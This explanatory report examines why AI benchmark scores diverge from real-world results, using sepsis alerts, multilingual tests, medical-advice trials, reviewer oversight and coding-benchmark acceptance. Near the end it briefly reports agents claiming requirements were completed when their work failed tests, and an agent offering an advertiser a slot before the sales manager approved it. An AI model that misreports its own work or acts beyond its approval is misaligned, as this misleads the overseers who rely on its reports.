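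PPV also doesn't fully measure the burden on staff. By the same calculation, about 5% of MetroHealth's patients would trigger an alert, compared with 15% of OHSU's. MetroHealth's alerts are wrong slightly more often, but there are only a third as many per patient.

The same arithmetic applies to the accounts department. Suppose a system refers 90% of faulty invoices and 2% of good ones to a clerk. If 5% of the firm's invoices are faulty, about 70% of the referrals are justified. If 0.5% are faulty, only about 18% of the referrals are justified, and the clerks may conclude that the system has got worse even though it still refers the same percentage of faulty invoices and of good ones.

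### What carried over and what did not

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 at three sites. Wong and colleagues found similar or higher AUROCs, from 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's figures were a fair guide to how well the model would rank patients. Version 2 also beat version 1 at all four sites, where version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, version 2's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

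Staff could see version 2's alerts during the study, so an alert might have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Because these are part of the study's definition of sepsis, the alert could then have looked correct. But the rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals introduced version 2, and two studies in which staff could not see the model's output found similar AUROCs. Dutta and colleagues measured 0.89 at nine hospitals around Boston with a locally trained model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.86 at three other hospitals for a version without local tuning.

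The good AUROCs therefore cannot be attributed entirely to fine-tuning. Wong and colleagues had no untuned version for comparison, and the model performed about as well without fine-tuning at the Tufts Medicine hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, though on different patients.

Hospitals needed different thresholds, even after fine-tuning. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation at Tufts. That threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At Emory it would catch more than 60%, but with more false alarms than a threshold of 37. A hospital can find its own threshold only by running the model on its own patients.

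The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a correct alert. When sepsis at any later point in the hospital stay counted, the four systems needed to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts to find one case. When it had to begin within 12 hours, they needed to evaluate 21 to 35. Similarly, Tuttle and colleagues counted 6 false alerts for every true one when they took each patient's highest score, but 24 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC dropped from 0.86 with the first method to 0.62 with the second.

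Wong and colleagues' main results exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour of care without blood count results, because Version 2 is unreliable in that hour without them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the 60% sensitivity falls to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The speed of a hospital's laboratory can therefore affect how many sepsis cases the model finds.

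### How easy comparisons raise the AUROC

A model can have a high AUROC at a site because many of the patients there are easy to classify. At the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, the overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of sepsis cases.

The overall figure can be so much higher because it includes comparisons between groups. If *s<sub>g</sub>* is the share of sepsis patients who belong to group *g*, *n<sub>h</sub>* is the share of other patients who belong to group *h*, and *A<sub>gh</sub>* is the probability that a sepsis patient from *g* scores higher than another patient from *h*, then

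$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_g \sum_h s_g\, n_h\, A_{gh}$$

The emergency department sent home about 70% of the patients without sepsis. Roughly half of all pairs therefore consist of an admitted patient with sepsis and someone well enough to leave, who are usually easy to tell apart. Only about 15% of pairs consist of two patients admitted through the emergency department. A doctor on a ward needs the model to distinguish between patients like these.

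The same effect may explain some of MetroHealth's lead. Half of its patients without sepsis left within about five hours, while half of those at OHSU stayed for a day or more. Wong and colleagues also note that version 2 did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two systems made up only of specialist referral hospitals. So MetroHealth's 0.92 is not evidence that the model would distinguish OHSU's patients better with MetroHealth's settings.

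### Errors that an average hides

Even at a single site, an average can conceal a group for whom the model works badly. Tuttle and colleagues divided the hospital stays at Tufts by age, using the threshold of 25 for everyone:

| Age | Hospital stays | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% | 0.86 |
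| Over 69 | 7,808 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% | 0.75 |
| **All patients** | **31,951** | **3.3%** | **62.0%** | **87.6%** | **14.5%** | **0.86** |

The model missed 35 of the 54 sepsis cases among the youngest patients, a sensitivity of 35.2%. This hardly affects the overall sensitivity, because only 5% of sepsis cases were in that group. If the model had missed all 54, the overall figure would still have been 60%. With so few cases, the group's sensitivity has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but even the top of that range is well below the overall figure.

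The oldest patients had the opposite problem, accounting for about a quarter of hospital stays but 61% of the false alarms, roughly 2,300 out of 3,800. A nurse on a ward for elderly patients would see far more false alarms than you would expect from the overall specificity of 87.6%.

These two problems need different remedies. The model ranks young patients well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but their scores are generally low, and most of those who develop sepsis score below the threshold of 25. A lower threshold for this group would catch more cases. The model ranks the oldest patients less well, so changing their threshold would only exchange false alarms for missed cases.

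An audit based on AUROC would have missed the problem with young patients, and one based on PPV would have rated them the best-served group. Wong and colleagues found no sign that version 2 did unusually badly for any age, sex, race or ethnicity after they allowed for differences in base rate. But they reported each group's base rate, typical scores and AUROC, not its sensitivity at a common threshold. At Tufts, age made the most difference, since sensitivity was fairly similar across racial groups, between 57% and 63%.

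### Language models across countries, languages and dialects

A language model's users also differ in where they live and how they write. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a question's language from the effect of the country it concerns. Native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate. The researchers asked eight models each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá.

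The country a question was about affected accuracy more than the language it was asked in. In English, the models answered about 50% of the British and American questions correctly on average, but 20% of the Nigerian ones. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead of English lowered accuracy by another 9 points. GPT-5.6 was wrong on 72% of the Nigerian questions in English and 78% in Yorùbá, and Claude Opus 5 was wrong on 72% and 76%. The three strongest models, including these two, were wrong on only 21% to 34% of the British and American questions.

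A test on American statistics could therefore badly mislead a Nigerian health agency, even one that works entirely in English. The result applies to facts a model has to recall, and a deployed system that could look up the official tables might do much better. The result also depends on the subject. When Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries, their best model correctly answered 26% of the questions about statistics, but 96% of those about culture and 98% of those about politics. The Nigerian questions are also not all independent, since 81 of them come from one survey report.

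Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives Claude Fable 5.2's scores in other languages as a percentage of its English score, and advises customers to test the languages they use. The scores come from Global-MMLU, which asks the same general-knowledge questions in 42 languages. They can be useful to an organisation whose staff write in Hausa, but they do not measure how much the model knows about Nigeria.

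Language matters more when an agent has to carry out a task. For *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated simulated phone tasks, such as handling email and calendar entries, into ten languages. Given three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at least once on 82.7% of tasks in English and on an average of 73.6% in the other languages, a gap of 9.1 points. The gap was 14.0 points on a single attempt and 17.5 points for success on all three. An organisation that needs the agent to work every time would therefore see a larger difference than the at-least-once figures suggest. Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the grading.

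A model's performance can also vary between varieties of English. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, rewrote requests to an email assistant in four of them. On one set of 50 conversations, GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate was 52.7% with the original wording. It fell by 14.7 points with Indian English and 8.7 with Singapore English, but did not change with Black South African English. On a second benchmark, Indian English lowered the success rate by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. A program produced the dialects by applying every grammatical feature it could, so real users' messages would probably cause fewer errors.

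Translation, like rewording, can change individual answers while average accuracy stays the same. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5, 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English, and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the languages. Yet each model answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions correctly in only one language. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but an engineering firm that had listed a model's failures in English could not assume that staff using it in Persian would see the same ones.

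## How the people using the model change the outcome

A benchmark gives the model a complete question and grades its reply directly. In ordinary use, a person decides what to tell the model, reads the answer and chooses what to do with it. The benchmark score would be the same even if a clerk asked about an invoice without mentioning that the firm had returned half the delivery, or ignored a correct warning about a supplier she had known for years.

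### A trial with the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people can use a language model to decide what to do about a medical problem. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten scenarios. Each scenario described the symptoms, medical history and daily life of someone with a condition such as gallstones, pneumonia or bleeding around the brain, and included irrelevant details. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

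Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer to the second question counted as correct if it named at least one condition on that list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

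| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

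### Where the conversations lost information

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. This drop of 26 percentage points came before participants had to judge any correct advice. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition even less often than the conversations did, by at least another 34 points.

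To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two participants described a brain bleed in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

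Participants had trouble picking out the right condition even when it appeared in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random. This problem doesn't show up when a model is tested alone, because a reply with one relevant condition and two irrelevant ones still counts as correct.

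### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They used MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, and selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's accuracy on the related questions with the results of the people who had used that model.

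The exam scores were higher than the participants' scores for naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their scores for choosing a course of action in 26. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the participants' results, so the gap was harder to correct for than a constant one would have been. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Some scenarios had few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for the brain bleed), so part of the weak correlation may be due to chance.

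The second test replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, discussed the scenario with one of the three models and then answered the same two questions. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions, but did not show which scenarios would be difficult for people. If a scenario was 10 points easier for the simulated patients, it was only 2 to 3 points easier for people choosing a course of action, and no easier for people naming conditions.

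The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten patients chose the right course of action or none did. The same model played every patient with the same instructions, whereas real people differ in what they notice and how they describe it.

Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, tested four models on simulated caregivers who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Each caregiver had a different personality, and auditors who had not seen the personality profiles could largely recover them from the dialogue. All four models talked more than they listened and offered solutions before exploring the caregiver's situation. The auditors' success shows that the simulated caregivers followed their profiles, but only a comparison with real caregivers could show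 whether the models would treat them the same way. The same uncertainty applies to τ-bench, whose airline customers are also simulated.

### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the three models they tested are now old. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the models behind ChatGPT have become significantly better at answering health questions. Such an improvement could well help people choose a course of action, since the old models were right only 56% of the time even when given the full scenario. It could do little to help people name conditions, since the old models working alone already did this correctly 95% of the time. To improve people's results on that task, a newer model would have to ask better questions and make its main suggestion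 clearer, which exam benchmarks don't test.

What users write can also mislead a newer system. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested this OpenAI product, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, the system recommended care that was not urgent enough. When a borderline case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the recommendation was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care. Patients who play down their own symptoms might have a similar effect, and cases written by clinicians would not show how often patients do this.

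### Two trials with doctors

Even trained doctors may not use a model well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work with their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. The doctors had an hour to complete up to six difficult cases. Graders, who did not know which group a doctor was in, gave points for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

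Doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt the researchers had refined. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompts might have helped the doctors, but the trial did not test this or any other explanation, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out.

A later trial used the same cases and scoring but changed how the doctors and the model worked together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) customised GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its conclusions with the doctor's and comment on where they disagreed. Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's analysis first and averaged 85%. The others first answered using conventional resources and averaged 75%, then consulted the AI and revised their answers, which raised their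 average to 82%. The AI alone had a median score of 89.5%, higher than either group's average.

Lin cites the two trials as evidence that the workflow changed while the model did not. The workflow was probably the main cause of the difference in results, but Lin's claim is too definite. The trials took place a year apart, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Everett's participants also had more experience with generative AI. The doctors who answered first had a second look at each case, which might have improved their scores a little even without the AI.

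Giving the model all the information from the start addresses the first loss in Bean and colleagues' study. A facilitator showed the doctors how to do this by pasting the entire case into the system. Similarly, an accounts department could have software send the model the invoice, order and delivery record instead of relying on a clerk to describe them.

The redesigned workflow also had problems. When doctors answered first, consulting the AI raised their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lowered it in 12. The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor working separately on the same case only 3% of the time. The AI was instructed to analyse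 the case before considering the doctor's answers, but it apparently did not do so reliably. Similarly, a model might check an invoice less critically if a clerk first tells it that the invoice looks fine.

Other trials suggest that the way people use a model affects whether it helps. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave a correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without it. The gain was 12.3 percentage points after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 22.6. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small pilot trial, teams of students could consult a language model however they liked. They were no faster or more accurate than teams without one, and in three of the 18 scenarios every team with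 the model chose a wrong answer.

### Trusting the model too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI's confidence was low. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right, but produced no significant gain on those it got wrong, where human judgement was most needed. When people saw the AI's incorrect answers, they adopted them more than half the time.

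People may also be more reluctant to correct a machine than a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which education experts saw identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. More than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they thought it came from an AI, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

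But people can also rely on a model too little. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, describes a fact-checking experiment in which people made poor use of AI advice mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study who left out correct suggestions may have made a similar mistake. Telling staff to be more sceptical of a model could therefore make them less likely to accept its errors but more likely to reject its correct answers.

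### Errors that get past a reviewer

Many organisations expect a human reviewer to catch the model's mistakes. If the model's error rate is *q* and reviewers catch a share *s* of the errors, then

$$\text{undetected failure rate} = q\,(1 - s)$$

Suppose the accounts department's clerks check every decision, and the firm replaces its model with a more accurate one:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
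| Error rate | 4% | 1% |
| Errors in 2,000 invoices | 80 | 20 |
| Share that the clerks catch | 90% | 50% |
| Errors that get through | 8 | 10 |
| Undetected failure rate | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The new model makes a quarter as many errors, but slightly more errors reach the suppliers because the clerks have become less careful. The firm would have fewer undetected failures only if the clerks caught more than 60% of the new model's errors. The firm still saves some work, since the clerks correct 10 decisions a month instead of 72.

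A catch rate of 90% is optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. So if a new model mainly eliminates obvious mistakes, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the rest, even when they work just as carefully.

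The experts in *EduPanel* also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If clerks behaved the same way with the new invoice model, they would catch about 9 of its 20 errors and question 198 correct decisions, so only about 4% of their objections would be justified. They would then have little reason to keep checking the model's decisions.

A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the work from one system and 29.6% from the other. A silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases without affecting the work, cannot measure the share of errors that reviewers would catch, because nobody has to decide whether to accept the output.

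### When errors become rare

Reviewers could catch fewer errors as a model improves simply because they are using their time sensibly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, a reviewer who spends *V* minutes on it misses the error with probability *e*<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup>, where *κ* is the average time needed to find it. An error takes *R* minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and costs *C* minutes of later work if not. The expected total time for checking and errors is

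$$V + q\big[(1 - e^{-V/\kappa})\,R + e^{-V/\kappa}\,C\big]$$

The reviewer should keep checking until another minute of checking saves less than a minute of expected later work. At that point,

$$q\,e^{-V/\kappa} = \frac{\kappa}{C - R}$$

The left side is the undetected failure rate, and the right side does not contain *q*. So as long as any checking is worthwhile, a more accurate model saves time but lets through just as many errors.

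In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 10 hours to deal with if it is missed, so the undetected failure rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the model is wrong 4% of the time, the reviewer should spend about 8 minutes on each draft and will catch 79% of the errors. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer should spend less than a minute and will catch only 15%. Improving the model doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through until its error rate falls below 0.85%, where checking takes more time than it saves.

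The exact result depends on the assumed search formula, but Lijo also proves that, with any formula, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate will never check more, or let fewer errors through, than one who knows the true rate. To test this, Lijo had an AI model review short financial briefs written by another AI. The reviewer missed no wrong figures when it knew the true error rate. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. An AI reviewer that follows explicit instructions about costs may behave quite differently from a person.

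People are more likely to miss things that are rare, an effect psychologists have also found in radiology and airport baggage screening. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells as these became rarer, and when 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, they missed 51.1% of those images.

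Taking a majority vote of seven students made the miss rate at 10% even higher, because a majority is usually wrong when its typical member is usually wrong. An accounts department with two clerks could instead stop a payment if either clerk objected. If each missed half the errors independently, together they would miss only a quarter, though they would also stop more correct payments. But clerks who see the same long run of correct invoices are unlikely to miss errors fully independently.

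The students' results make it likely that a clerk's catch rate would fall, but they do not show by how much, because the students were classifying cells rather than reviewing a model's work. Organisations may have to pay to prevent that fall. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as AI errors become rarer.

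Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a platform where people label medical images. Only 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells, but the researchers varied that share in the practice images, on which people received feedback. Those who practised on equal numbers of cancerous and healthy cells missed fewer cancerous ones in the unlabelled images. The accounts department could try mixing invoices with known faults into the clerks' queue and telling them afterwards which ones they had missed.

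## From passing a test to finished work that the organisation accepts

A benchmark's grader applies whatever standard its designers could turn into a quick check, rather than the department's standard that a clerk uses to review an invoice. The difference is easiest to see in software development, because programmers use automatic tests and also review each other's work before accepting it.

### Code that passed its tests

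SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times, takes its 500 problems from open-source software projects. An agent receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. Its changed code must pass tests that the agent has not seen, which check that the fault is gone and that the rest of the program still works. In a real project, a change must also satisfy a maintainer, who shares responsibility for the code and decides whether to merge the change.

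In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by agents using five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

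Since the maintainers turned down almost a third of work that was once good enough, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% they accepted. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate was 34/68, or 50%. Adjusted acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These gaps are consistent with an average test score of just under 60% and an average acceptance rate of about 23%, or about 33% after adjustment.

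The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on only 47 human changes, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's error figures don't include this margin. With it included, the adjusted gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points.

Maintainers rejected some changes that passed the tests but did not fix the problem, and others that broke other code. For many of the rejected changes, the only fault was poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the problems and its successor Claude Opus 4 on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's changes. On most of the problems where Opus 4 improved, it went from failing the tests to passing them with code that maintainers still would not merge.

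METR does not conclude that agents cannot produce acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally reads the maintainer's comments and tries again. METR also thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality faults. Some of the rejected changes may therefore have been nearly finished. In the accounts department, similarly, a correctly approved invoice with the wrong tax code might need only a one-line correction from a clerk. But even when METR counted a change as successful if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the adjusted scores were about half the automated ones.

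### Flawed tests and remembered answers

METR assumed that any change that failed the tests was unacceptable. Its maintainers checked this on 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, found more faults. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked engineers to audit 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. One set of tests calls a function named "get_annotation", which the description does not mention, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

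If the tests often reject good work, METR's gap is too large, because a maintainer would have accepted some of the changes that failed. One problem in 27 comes from a small sample, so the true share could be as high as 19%. But a change rejected by a flawed test may still be bad, so OpenAI's 59.4% cannot simply replace METR's figure.

OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test problems or their answers. To check for this, the company used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. When given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the problem's text and the fix, including line numbers.

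Contamination violates Freiesleben and Zezulka's condition that the items be independent of the model. If a model remembers the answers to a share *c* of the items and solves a share *a* of the others, then

$$\text{score} = c + (1 - c)\,a$$

With *c* at 20% and *a* at 70%, the score is 76%. The accounts department's invoices are not on the public internet, so if they were exactly as hard as the benchmark's items, the model would get only 70% of them right. A rival model that had seen none of the answers and solved 74% of both the benchmark items and the invoices would rank lower on the benchmark but do better in the department. OpenAI's questioning shows that *c* is above zero for all three models but does not measure it.

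A model can also pass a flawed test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that was not specified in the problem description, and the model recalled it from the software's release history in its written reasoning.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Yet the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers found this fault in 9.4% of the tasks. A benchmark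 can reject good work on some tasks and accept bad work on others, and the overall score does not show which is more common.

### Measures that take the place of the aim

A test can also be free of errors but measure the wrong thing. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) discuss 28 cases from education, health care, software and law in which systems did well on a standard measure but performed disappointingly in use. They picked the cases to support an argument, so the number can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. The cases are more useful as examples of the different ways a measure can fail to capture what it is meant to.

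They call one of these proxy displacement, in which people adopt a measure because it is easy to calculate, then treat it as the goal. One health care system used patients' cost to the insurer as a stand-in for their medical need, and as a result enrolled too few Black patients in care. Coding benchmarks check whether a program gives the right output, but in one experiment, nearly 40% of the solutions that a coding assistant generated had security vulnerabilities.

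Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term "temporal collapse" for when a test measures performance with the system's help but misses what happens later. Students may finish more exercises with a chatbot but remember less of the material. An accounts department could have a similar problem if its clerks stopped handling ordinary invoices and, after a year, were slower to recognise an odd one. In the remaining failure, distributional concealment, an average hides a group that the system serves badly, such as the youngest sepsis patients at Tufts.

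Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure utility, which they define as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal through using the system:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

*C* is a set of separate measures, such as decision quality and retention, because a single total could hide a loss in one behind a gain in another. The paper considers the objection that better benchmarks would be enough, and replies that a benchmark that measures cost will not measure health, however difficult it is. That is right about health, but it applies less well to METR's results, where a grader that also checked the project's style rules would probably have closed part of the gap.

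### When every requirement has to be met

Scores also drift away from finished work when a task has many parts. To finish an invoice, the system may have to find the order, match each line, choose the cost centre, apply the tax code, attach the receipt and notify the buyer. If a task has *n* requirements and the system meets each with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all is

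$$P(\text{all } n \text{ met}) = p^n$$

If each invoice has 20 requirements and the model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 on 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, of invoices. The model would score 95% on a benchmark that gave credit for each requirement, but the clerks would have to correct 64% of the invoices.

Real failures are rarely independent, because several can have the same cause. Suppose one invoice in ten is a poor scan. The system meets each of the 20 requirements 68% of the time on poor scans and 98% of the time on the rest, so the average is still 95%. It now completes 0.9 × 0.98<sup>20</sup> + 0.1 × 0.68<sup>20</sup>, or 60%, of the invoices. It makes as many errors as before, but more of them fall on the same invoices. An average of 95% is compatible with any completion rate from 0%, if every invoice has exactly one error, to 95%, if all the errors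 fall on the same 5% of invoices.

Systems can also correct their own mistakes. If a system gets each requirement right 95% of the time at first and then repairs half of its errors, it meets each requirement 97.5% of the time and completes 60% of the invoices. If it repairs four in five errors, it completes 82%. So one cannot predict the result of a long task just by multiplying the success rates of short ones.

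But an agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave coding agents 101 assignments in simulated companies, where they had to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records. The agents' work failed the tests for 31% of the requirements they reported as completed.

The agent must also notice a mistake before others act on it. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent, working as a television programming director, offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. The agent later told the advertiser that no replacement date was confirmed, but by then the advertiser was already treating the slot as available. Some mistakes, such as a wrong cost centre, can be corrected at the end of the month, but a supplier can act on a mistaken email as soon as it arrives.

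### From partial credit to complete work

Several recent benchmarks report both how much of a task agents get right and how often they complete all of it. Rox, a company that sells AI for sales work, launched one in December 2026 with 36 sales tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026), most leading models scored about 85% to 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. A model would have about the same completion rate if each task had nine or ten independent requirements and the model met each one 88% of the time.

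Rox has a commercial interest in showing that general models are not enough for sales work. Its scoring rules also affect what the 30% means. A material mistake, such as quoting the wrong price, reduces a task's score to zero. A model with an average of 88% can have scored zero on at most 12% of the tasks, so most of its incomplete tasks must have been partly right and free of material mistakes. A sales manager who is happy to fill in a missing detail would count far fewer than 70% of all the tasks as failures.

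Partial scores can improve without more work getting finished. In Xuan's assignments, the two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new functions but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Giving GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start raised their share of passed tests by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) applies the strict standard to a whole working day. Each of its 56 simulated companies has nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent must handle routine duties while working on a project that needs help from other departments. It passes a day only if it completes every required responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

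These large differences may come from much smaller differences in how reliably agents meet each requirement. If a day had 20 independent requirements, an agent would need to meet each one 98.2% of the time to pass 70% of days, and 92.3% of the time to pass 20%. A manager who checked one item at a time would see little difference between the two agents, but it would matter a lot to a manager who wanted to leave them unsupervised all day.

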